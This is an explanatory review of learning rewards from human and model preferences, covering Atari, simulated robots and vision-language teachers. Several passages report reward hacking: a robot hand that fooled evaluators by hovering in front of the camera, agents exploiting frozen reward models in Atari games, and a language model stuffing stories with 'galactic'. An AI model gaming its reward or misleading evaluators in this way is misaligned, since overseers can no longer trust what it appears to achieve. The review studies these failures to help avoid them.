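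Longer clips would give people more context, and the team found that they provided the reward model with more information per clip but less per frame. Very short clips saved little human time, because people need a moment to work out what is going on. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time increased linearly with clip length, which was one or two seconds. They used this length for every game, and it may have been too short for Q\*bert.

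People can also misjudge a clip that seems clear. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera. This looked like grasping, so the evaluators rewarded it. OpenAI solved that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

### Asking where reward models disagree

If people can judge only 0.55% of the steps, choosing those steps well seems sensible. Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers. For every pair of clips that a person would see, the program drew ten candidate pairs. Each model predicted the chance that a person would prefer the left clip, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

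The following example shows what this rule selects. The last column gives the information an answer would provide about which of the three models is right. It is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty, in bits) of the average prediction, minus the average entropy of the three predictions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
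| All expect a toss-up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| All expect "left" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 bits |

Only the pair in the top row can separate the models. All three models predict the toss-up equally well whichever way the person answers, even though it looks uncertain. Even a perfect question yields little information, because a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

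The rule had mixed results in practice. Christiano and colleagues found that some tasks went better when they chose pairs at random instead. Gleave and Irving interpreted those results as showing a benefit from the rule in about three quarters of the tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice on Atari and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed the reward model's updates.

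One reason a well-chosen question can do harm is that the rule tends to pick clips of similar quality, which Mu and colleagues showed people often judge wrongly. But this can't explain the results of the 2017 tests, in which a program gave the answers and made no mistakes.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation. They trained an agent to cross a square field to a goal, using PEBBLE, a later preference-learning system that keeps a long record of the agent's past behaviour. Choosing clips by disagreement often meant choosing ones from places the agent no longer visited. Answers about those clips may have improved the reward model overall, but not where the agent needed it. Choosing only recent clips worked much better. On simulated walking and running tasks, drawing even 20% of the questions from the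 whole record made results worse.

This probably explains less of the harm in 2017, because Christiano and colleagues already took their candidates from the agent's latest behaviour. They call their rule a crude approximation, and the variance of three predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. It is still unclear what exactly went wrong in those tasks.

The rule has worked less well with language models. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons of text summaries and found no significant gain over random choice. The models' disagreement correlated only weakly with their errors, at most 0.36, probably because they all started from the same pre-trained language model and stayed too similar to disagree usefully.

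*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different rule, which favours questions with varied answers and then pairs of answers that the model itself scores far apart. This brought no consistent gain either, and each round of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

Researchers are still developing the idea, at least for robots. Zhou and Biyik select questions by expected information, the quantity in the table's last column, and estimate it without training several models. On simulated control tasks, their method used the answers at least as efficiently as an ensemble and ran much faster. Their clips came from a fixed collection, so the agent's behaviour could not drift away from what the questions covered.

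### When the questions stop

Even a clever rule can only choose among clips that the agent has produced. Christiano and colleagues showed how much this matters by asking all their questions at the beginning of training. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the opponent misses, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same rally endlessly.

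An untrained Pong player misses nearly every ball and hardly ever scores, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about winning a point. Once the agent could return the ball, it was in situations that nobody had judged. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the reward model then has to estimate rewards without any feedback and can set them too high. If a person had been asked to compare clips throughout training, they would have seen the rallies and could have preferred clips in which the agent scored.

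Clips that show only good behaviour also teach a reward model too little about bad behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents together with their reward models, then froze the reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. On a simulated running robot, they gave the original agents 8 million steps of practice instead of 1 million, with the same number of comparisons. The original agents improved, but the new agents trained with the resulting reward models did worse. The researchers hypothesized that the comparisons now came mostly from good running, so the reward model was little use for training a beginner.

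In a simpler test, an agent earned rewards for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the comparisons provided little information about the other room, and some reward models gave parts of it high scores for no reason. New agents trained on a single reward model sometimes ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five models removed these failures because their errors about the unfamiliar room partly cancelled out. An ensemble can therefore be useful even if it chooses questions poorly.

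In the Atari experiments, the reward model supplied rewards for about 9,000 steps of play for each human answer. A reward model can generalize from so few judgements as long as the unjudged steps resemble the judged ones. This makes human feedback practical when the agent occasionally behaves well or when people can see it getting closer to doing so. But the reward model learns only from what the agent has already done.

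## Atari games without a score: why preferences needed demonstrations

In the backflip experiment, the hopper's random movements differed enough for people to say which clip was better. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play rarely even reaches the first key, so most pairs of early clips give people nothing to choose between. Ibarz and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018 when they trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. They argued that comparisons alone fall short because random exploration shows people too little variety to judge, and because each person's comparisons convey only "a few hundred bits per hour." To address this, they had an expert play each game a few times before training began.

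### A few hundred bits per hour

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The contractors in 2017 took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, or 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. At one bit each, that is up to 1,200 bits an hour, more than "a few hundred".

Mistakes account for much of the difference. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators got 5% to 10% of the comparisons wrong. By the standard formula for a noisy yes-or-no channel, an answer carries at most 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.53 bits at 10%. At the 750 answers an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, the limit is between 400 and 540 bits an hour. Predictable answers lower the figure further, so if nearly every pair is a tie, another tie adds little information.

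Their largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons per game, which took about nine hours of human labeling. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so even without mistakes the total is at most 850 bytes, the size of 850 characters of plain text.

A person who instead plays the game chooses one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second. These choices could convey up to 225,000 bits an hour, but the true figure is far lower because players often hold the stick in one direction. A demonstration also reaches parts of the game that random play would not.

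### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

The experts' recordings contained between three and nine episodes per game. For Montezuma's Revenge there were five, about 20 minutes of play in all. Training then went through four stages:

1. The policy learned to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It played the game, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from this play. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds.
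3. The reward model trained on the answers, and the policy trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
4. The agent played for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. Between rounds, the annotator compared new clips and the reward model trained on all the answers so far.

The first clips the annotator saw therefore came from a policy that already imitated an expert. Some could show the explorer fetching the key.

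The learning algorithm was a version of DQN that keeps the demonstrations in memory permanently and continues to imitate them. It penalises the network unless the expert's action has an estimated value at least 1 higher than every other action. This pushes the agent strongly towards the expert's actions, because Ibarz and colleagues scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05. A margin of 1 therefore equals the total reward from 20 steps that are each one standard deviation above average.

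They compared four set-ups:

- *Imitation*: the policy learns from demonstrations only.
- *Preferences alone*: the agent starts from random play and learns from comparisons, as in 2017.
- *Demonstrations and preferences*: the four stages above.
- *Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels*: before stage 3, a program also pairs each of the 1,000 clips from stage 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration as better.

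The automatic labels require no human time beyond the demonstrations, and they are never ties. But they are crude, because they favour whatever the expert was doing, even just walking down a corridor.

Every set-up that used comparisons also ran with a half, a quarter and a sixth of the 6,800 answers. In most experiments, a program gave the answers by comparing the clips' true scores, but contractors gave them in a smaller number of runs.

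### Results by game

The table shows average scores with all 6,800 answers from the program. For reference, the last column shows the same algorithm with demonstrations and the true score at every step.

| | Expert's demonstrations | Preferences alone | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
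| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations made the most difference in the top four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and the detective game Private Eye, comparisons alone achieved nothing, and in Hero, more comparisons didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. Comparisons failed in these games because the clips didn't contain enough to judge. Delay and human error can't explain the failures, since the program that compared the clips answered immediately and made no mistakes.

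In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons plus demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 comparisons alone. At 750 comparisons an hour, the 1,100 take about an hour and a half. The demonstrations lasted another 84 minutes, so the total was about three hours of human time instead of nine. Across the games, Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for the same performance.

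About 1,000 comparisons were also enough to beat imitation in seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons to the demonstrations made performance much worse unless the demonstrations also supplied automatic labels. A likely reason is that Private Eye awards points so rarely that most comparisons were ties, which left the reward model with little to learn from. Following its scores could then only pull the policy away from a good imitation. The automatic labels gave the reward model 1,000 clear preferences to start with.

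Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro. The expert scored less than half as much as agents that learned from comparisons alone, so constantly training the agent to imitate the expert held it back. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out this imitation during training, which helped in Enduro but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because the expert never used the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball around behind them.

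### Reward pits

Human annotators can recognise a promising move before it earns any points, so they could in principle do better than a program in games that are hard to explore. The contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

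Suppose the reward model gives an agent 2 points for heading toward an unexplored exit and subtracts 1 for turning back. The agent can then gain a point per round trip by walking back and forth without ever leaving the room. The same flaw made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle go round in circles. Rewards based on a potential function prevent this because they sum to zero around any loop, but people who compare two clips at a time have no way to ensure that their choices produce such rewards.

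Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, describe a mechanism that could produce such pits. They argue that people judge a clip by how good its decisions are, rather than by the reward collected in it. A correct measure of decision quality would give the best available move 0 and every worse move a negative number, so no loop could have a positive total. But adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. If the constant is too high, good moves earn a positive reward each time the agent makes them, and the agent can do best by going in circles forever.

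Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated preferences, comparing agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that simply took the highest-rated move. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. The researchers had predicted which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total, and they were right in 73 of those 75 runs. They do not discuss the Atari agents, so the connection between those agents and reward pits is only plausible.

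Human shaping had helped in Enduro in 2017, when contractors rewarded progress towards passing a car. A likely difference from Montezuma's Revenge is how soon progress earns points. Catching up with a car usually leads to passing it within seconds, whereas heading for an exit may earn nothing for a long time.

The contractors' views of good play caused other problems. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Beamrider was the only one of the nine games where the agent played better with human answers than with the program's.

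Mistakes also mattered more in Montezuma's Revenge than in most other games. If 950 of 1,000 pairs are true ties, an annotator who wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the ties produces about 48 false preferences, nearly as many as the 50 real ones.

### Why the reward model could not be frozen

A reward model that has trained one agent to play well can fail when it is reused to train another. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the score predicted by the reward model rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

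*Specification Gaming Examples*, an online list of such exploits, describes what the agents were doing. In Hero, the model rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave the reward slightly too early, for a move that only looked like grabbing the key. In Private Eye, it rewarded moves that only seemed to lead to a suspect's capture.

These errors arise partly because the model learns from comparisons that reflect the total reward of a 25-step clip, not which step earned it. If the explorer always takes the key right after jumping towards it, a model that rewards the jump predicts people's choices as well as one that rewards the key. The error does harm only once an agent learns to collect the reward repeatedly by jumping, missing the key and jumping again.

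*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that only new comparisons can correct such an error, as with the endless Pong rallies of 2017, and that a frozen reward model gets none. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued, the true score sometimes dropped while the reward model's scores rose, but the true score then recovered.

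The correction was delayed, though, because contractors labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent played roughly 1.2 million steps in between. Demonstrations made rare and expensive feedback less of a problem, but they did not shorten this delay.

Later experiments with language models support continued feedback but suggest that it isn't a complete fix. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds, with new comparisons from a simulated judge in each round. The language model exploited the reward model less from round to round, especially when they trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together. The gains faded after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

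In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a larger language model to write stories, using a fixed reward model. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a second task, counselling, they retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, but the language model still exploited it. Having another language model look for new bad habits throughout training and penalise them worked better, and is closer to what the Atari annotators did.

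### Who can give a demonstration?

Christiano and colleagues wanted to use feedback from non-experts to teach tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily perform. Using demonstrations sacrifices part of both aims. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that demonstrations have to come from people who are good at the task, which can make them much more expensive than judgements.

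But very few demonstrations may be enough. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiments with 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, and performance still improved significantly in the games that needed them. Half the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them. An episode of Montezuma's Revenge lasted around four minutes, so even paying an expert to record one would cost little.

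The demonstrator doesn't always have to be good. The expert never won a recorded game of Pong, yet agents trained on the recordings won by 19 points on average. But Pong hardly needs demonstrations. In the games that do need them, the expert played excellently, so the results give little evidence of how well a mediocre player's demonstrations would have worked.

Theory gives a similar picture. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an agent that first imitates n demonstrations and then learns from T comparisons, considering only policies close to the imitated one. Its regret, the total value it loses compared with the best policy, grows at most like

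√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ)

Here γ is the probability of the rarest situation the expert gets into. With 1,000 comparisons, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 cuts the first term by about 60% and the second by 90%. But the proof assumes that the expert plays optimally. If the best policy is far from the expert's, as in Enduro, an agent that stays close to the expert can't find it.

An agent can learn more from demonstrations if the method keeps comparing them with the agent's behaviour. The automatic labels used in 2018 covered only the agent's first clips, whereas Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, rank good demonstrations above the agent's behaviour throughout training. On four simulated control tasks, their method clearly beat the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and then from preferences.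 It can also learn from failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the agent's behaviour, so even someone who can't do the task can contribute. All the feedback in these tests was simulated, and the best mix of feedback varied from task to task.

Demonstrations must also match the agent's observations. Ibarz and colleagues once blanked out the score slightly differently in the recordings than on the agent's screen, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended on demonstrations. With a robot, the mismatch can be much larger, because a person's body moves differently from the robot's. For example, a person can't show a one-legged hopper how to backflip by doing a backflip. For such tasks, the agent has to produce varied enough behavior by itself before people have anything useful to compare.

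## Simulated robots that explore before they ask for feedback

In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the agent first explores without human feedback until it has varied behaviour to show. People then compare clips of that behaviour. Lee and colleagues taught a simulated hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with about 900 in the 2017 experiment. The backflips have no score, so nobody can say whether the two robots flipped equally well.

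### Exploring without a judge

An untrained robot moves its joints at random. This rarely takes it far, and a person can make little sense of the result. PEBBLE therefore begins with an intrinsic reward for reaching states unlike those the robot has visited before:

bonus(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s is the robot's current state, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and s_k is the k-th nearest state in its memory. The bonus is high when s_k is far from s. Doubling that distance adds 0.69 to the bonus, however large the distance was.

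The logarithm comes from entropy, which measures how widely the agent's visits are spread. Suppose the memory holds n states, each a list of D numbers. A ball around s that just reaches s_k contains about k of them, and its volume grows with the distance to the power D. The density of visits near s is therefore roughly proportional to

k / (n × ‖s − s_k‖^D)

The negative logarithm of this density is D × log ‖s − s_k‖ plus a constant, and entropy is the average of that negative logarithm. An agent that maximizes the bonus will therefore spread out its visits. The formula also works when no state ever repeats exactly, a condition that rules out simple visit counts for robots as it did for video games.

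The exploration phase lasts only 10,000 steps and needs no human time. It reduces the number of answers needed from people because the first clips they see already differ from each other. Without it, many early comparisons would be close to ties.

New states are not always useful, though. A robot arm can reach thousands of new positions in empty air without touching the drawer it is supposed to open. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) replaced this exploration phase with imitation of one to three demonstrations. They argue that this helps most on hard tasks, where exploring for its own sake rarely finds anything relevant.

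### Rescoring old experience

After PEBBLE explores, a person compares pairs of clips and three reward models train on the answers. The policy then trains on the reward models' average score, and the two steps repeat.

The on-policy training used in 2017 copes well with a changing reward, but it throws away experience after using it, so the agent needs much more practice and people have to supervise for longer. Lee and colleagues chose soft actor-critic (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm that stores old experience and trains on it repeatedly.

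Stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. After 20 changes, the memory contains scores from 20 different versions of the model, and the same movement may have earned a high reward from one and a low reward from another. PEBBLE solves this by *relabelling*, which means recalculating the reward for every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

Relabelling takes some computation but no human time. It lets a new comparison change the rewards for everything in memory, including what the agent did while exploring. It also makes late answers less of a problem, because they still correct the scores of earlier behaviour.

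Lee and colleagues tested how much each technique contributed on a four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling improved its performance substantially. Adding the exploration phase made it learn even faster and walk better at the end.

With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE also matched SAC trained on the true reward on three simulated robots. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. When Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to this updated version, it improved on two of the three robots, so exploring first can help even without relabelling.

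In these tests the comparisons came from a *scripted teacher*, a program that compares behaviour using the true reward. Lee and colleagues also gave feedback themselves, judging one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. Besides the backflip, they used 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg.

In another experiment, a two-legged robot trained with the benchmark's own reward formula reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to use both. These results show that a person can teach such behaviours quickly, but the people giving the comparisons had designed the method and knew what to look for.

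### Exploring where the reward models disagree

PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before the first question. From then on the agent mostly follows the reward model, and people can only judge what it happens to do. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus that keeps the agent exploring. Their method, RUNE, uses the following reward for each step:

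total reward = mean(r₁, r₂, r₃) + β × standard deviation(r₁, r₂, r₃)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the scores from the three reward models. If the models give a movement 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.33. The weight β starts at 0.05, so the bonus is about 0.016. The scores themselves lie between −1 and 1, so a bonus this small matters mainly when the agent's options have nearly equal predicted rewards, as they do early in training.

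The weight shrinks as 0.05 × (1 − ρ)^t, where t is the number of training steps. With ρ = 0.0001, it halves about every 6,900 steps, so the agent explores less as people answer more questions.

Christiano and colleagues chose questions by disagreement, which picks out the uncertain clips among those the agent has already produced. RUNE makes the agent produce more uncertain clips.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a benchmark of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening drawers and unlocking doors. The table shows some of the final success rates, with standard deviations over five runs.

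| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

The results vary widely between runs. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give a mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The improvement on Sweep Into with 10,000 comparisons could therefore be due to a single run, and on Door Unlock one run in five probably failed even with RUNE. Liang and colleagues also tried three values of ρ and reported the best.

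The evidence that RUNE helps is more convincing than the evidence for how much it helps. Across seven tasks with two budgets each, RUNE did better in twelve cases and equally well in the other two, where both versions always succeeded. Ordinary novelty bonuses during training also made PEBBLE learn faster, but less so than RUNE. This suggests that it helps to seek out situations where the *reward* is uncertain, not just unfamiliar ones.

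A scripted teacher gave all the answers. People needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison in 2017, and at that rate 5,000 answers would take four to seven hours. People would also make mistakes that the script doesn't.

### Questions about places the agent has left

PEBBLE's long memory is useful for training the policy, but it contains a lot of behaviour that the agent no longer shows. Choosing questions from this memory by disagreement can waste people's answers on places where the policy no longer goes, as happened with the agent that had to cross a square field. Hu and colleagues call this *query-policy misalignment*.

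They give a bound that shows why such answers help so little. Let ε be the reward model's average error in the situations that the current policy gets into, and let α be the average error in estimating future rewards there. The error in judging the policy's actions is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1. Errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the formula at all. Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuition and not as a tight estimate.

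The fix, called QPA, has three parts. It draws questions at random from only the agent's most recent attempts, usually the last ten. It takes half of the policy's training data from those same attempts and half from the whole memory. It also cuts each judged pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs, so the reward model gets more training examples from the same answer.

The table compares average results over five runs, again with a scripted teacher. The first five rows are scores and the last two are success rates. The last column shows SAC trained on the true reward.

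| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |

In two-legged walking, QPA did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. The gains on the robot-arm tasks were much smaller than the spread between runs, which was about 40 percentage points for both methods. Using recent questions without QPA's other two parts considerably improved results on three walking and running tasks.

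Hu and colleagues distinguish between exploring through the agent's actions and exploring through the questions people are asked. SAC itself rewards varied actions, and QPA did worse when they removed this feature. So the agent should keep trying new things, and people should judge what it is doing now. RUNE is compatible with this because it sends the agent into unfamiliar and uncertain situations before anyone has to judge them.

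A reward model trained mainly on recent behaviour could be of little use if someone later reuses it to train a new agent from scratch, like the models that McKinney and colleagues trained mostly on competent running.

### How few questions could be enough?

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2022), Kong and Yang mathematically analysed an agent that explores before it asks for feedback. The agent first collects experience from across the environment without any reward for the task, which is called *reward-free exploration*. It then asks a person to label a small selection of actions as good or bad. It uses these labels and the stored experience to work out a policy without any more practice.

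The selection rule resembles choosing questions by how much reward models disagree. The agent looks at all possible models of the judge that nearly agree on the questions chosen so far, then picks the question on which two of them can differ most. Since the rule doesn't use the judge's answers, the agent can choose the whole batch in advance and wait for a slow judge only once.

The number of questions grows roughly like

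H × dim² / Δ²

where H is the length of an attempt and dim measures how complicated the judge's standards might be. If the judge's standards depend on a weighted sum of known features, dim is about the number of features. Δ is the margin by which the judge beats a coin toss. A judge who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3, and one who is right only 60% of the time has a margin of 0.1 and needs to answer about nine times as many questions.

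The formula doesn't include the complexity of the environment or the desired accuracy of the policy. Those affect how much the agent has to explore, which can still take a very long time, but they don't require more human answers. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies a similar idea to comparisons. Its algorithm first designs a way of exploring, then uses it to generate pairs of attempts for people to judge.

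Kong and Yang's questions cover everything the agent has explored, a practice Hu and colleagues found wasteful. The findings probably differ because their assumptions do. Kong and Yang's proof assumes that the judge's standards belong to a known and fairly simple family, so an answer about one situation provides reliable information about others. A neural network trained on 100 comparisons comes with no such guarantee, so it makes sense to use those comparisons on behavior the current policy produces.

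### Vision-language models as teachers

Recent work replaces the person with a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the 2024 method RL-VLM-F, the model receives two images of the robot and a description of the task, and picks the image closer to the goal. A reward model then trains on these choices as it would on human ones.

The error rates vary widely. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 comparisons per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 13% to 16% of comparisons wrong on three robot-arm tasks, while several small models got half wrong, no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues found that the older Gemini 1.5 Flash got 36.4% wrong on Drawer Open and up to 50% wrong on two other tasks.

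Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, chose small vision language models that run on a single graphics processor. These were right in 48% to 75% of cases. One was strongly biased towards whichever image came second. On a window-opening task, it chose the second image 94% of the time, although each image appeared equally often in both positions.

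Huang and colleagues handled wrong answers by training three reward models that filter each other's data. Each model passes the 60% of answers that best fit its predictions to the next model for training. On Drawer Open with Gemini's answers, this filtering and a few demonstrations led to a success rate of about 90%, compared with about 20% for RL-VLM-F, or 40% with a demonstration. Neither method did well on the two tasks with error rates of up to 50%, which is unsurprising because answers that are wrong half the time carry no information.

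Müller and Kudenko instead limited the damage that wrong answers can do. They used the learned scores as a potential function, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best. In a door-opening task with simulated teachers of different accuracy, learning clearly sped up once the teacher was at least 60% accurate. Even with a teacher that was always wrong, the agent eventually learned the task. But this protection works only if the agent also receives a true reward for completing the task, which the other methods here don't need.

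These models, like people, have trouble with similar images. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of images from recorded demonstrations and let them decline to answer. The table shows the averages.

| Frames between the two images | No answer | Correct, when answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
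| More than 30 | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The last row covers only two of the four tasks. Demonstrations also make the comparison easier than it would be in training, because they show steady progress towards the goal. An untrained robot makes hardly any progress, so even images taken far apart may show no difference in progress for the model to detect.

Wu and colleagues call this a "bootstrapping paradox", in which the agent needs a reward to produce relevant behaviour, but the reward model needs relevant behaviour to learn from. They get around it by having a vision-language model write a rough reward program based on distances, such as the distance between the gripper and the drawer handle. The agent trains on this program until it stops improving, then switches to the reward model. They also let a random policy take over occasionally to keep the agent's behaviour varied.

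With a simulated teacher that abstains and errs about as often as the real models, the final success rate was about 25% when neither measure was used. The rough reward program raised it to 67%, the random interruptions to 74%, and both together to 88%. The teacher was equally unreliable in all four cases, so the improvement came from giving it better behaviour to judge.

On six Meta-World tasks with a real vision-language model as the teacher, the full method averaged 88.9% and RL-VLM-F 65.1%. But results for the same method differ widely between papers, and the experimental setup can matter as much as the method. On Drawer Open, RL-VLM-F succeeded 34% of the time in Wu and colleagues' test, about 20% in Huang and colleagues' and 100% in Chen and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues randomised the starting positions, which wasn't done in the original RL-VLM-F experiments, and Chen and colleagues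 tested the best version saved during training.

Asking a vision-language model can also be slow. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, each comparison took about 30 seconds, several times longer than people needed in 2017. They therefore trained a small network to predict which pairs the model could judge. On Drawer Open, this cut the comparisons needed to reach a 30% success rate from 1,640 to 960, and the total time from 13.6 to 9.1 hours.

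In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) do not ask people questions. Instead, they measure how closely an image matches a written description of the goal, which takes about 5 milliseconds. This measure ordered the stages of a task correctly 72% of the time. They used it only to supplement a hand-written reward.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, try to get more information from each question by having GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five images at once. A ranking of five implies ten pairwise comparisons and can carry up to 6.9 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two images. They model the probability of a ranking of five as the chance of picking the top image from all five, times the chance of picking the second from the remaining four, and so on. With two images, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The best setting reached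 a mean success rate of 86%, but rankings did not consistently beat pairs.

Even with this much stronger teacher, Katkuri and colleagues kept PEBBLE's exploration phase, because without it the first ranking would include images from only about one attempt. They acknowledge that the phase is awkward for real robots, which could do damage while exploring without any feedback.

Wu and colleagues trained a real robot arm from scratch. They confined it to a safe area and penalised it for pushing against obstacles. It learned to open a drawer after 18,200 steps and 720 comparisons by a vision-language model. A person would have needed 36 to 60 minutes to make those comparisons. But the training took more than five hours of robot time, and after each of the roughly 364 attempts, someone had to put the drawer back by hand.

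## Robots trained with a person present: live feedback and corrections

A person who has to reset a robot's task after each attempt, as in Wu and colleagues' drawer experiment, can also judge the robot while it moves or take over the controls. Feedback then arrives within seconds and can cover any part of an attempt. But training can go only as fast as the robot moves and the person can follow, so the robot has to learn from far less experience than the 70 hours of practice the simulated hopper had in 2017.

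### Pressing a key for good or bad

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve of its actions and another to disapprove. TAMER trains a model to predict the trainer's feedback on each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't add up future feedback, because a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it leads. The delay between a good action and its reward therefore shrinks to the trainer's reaction time.

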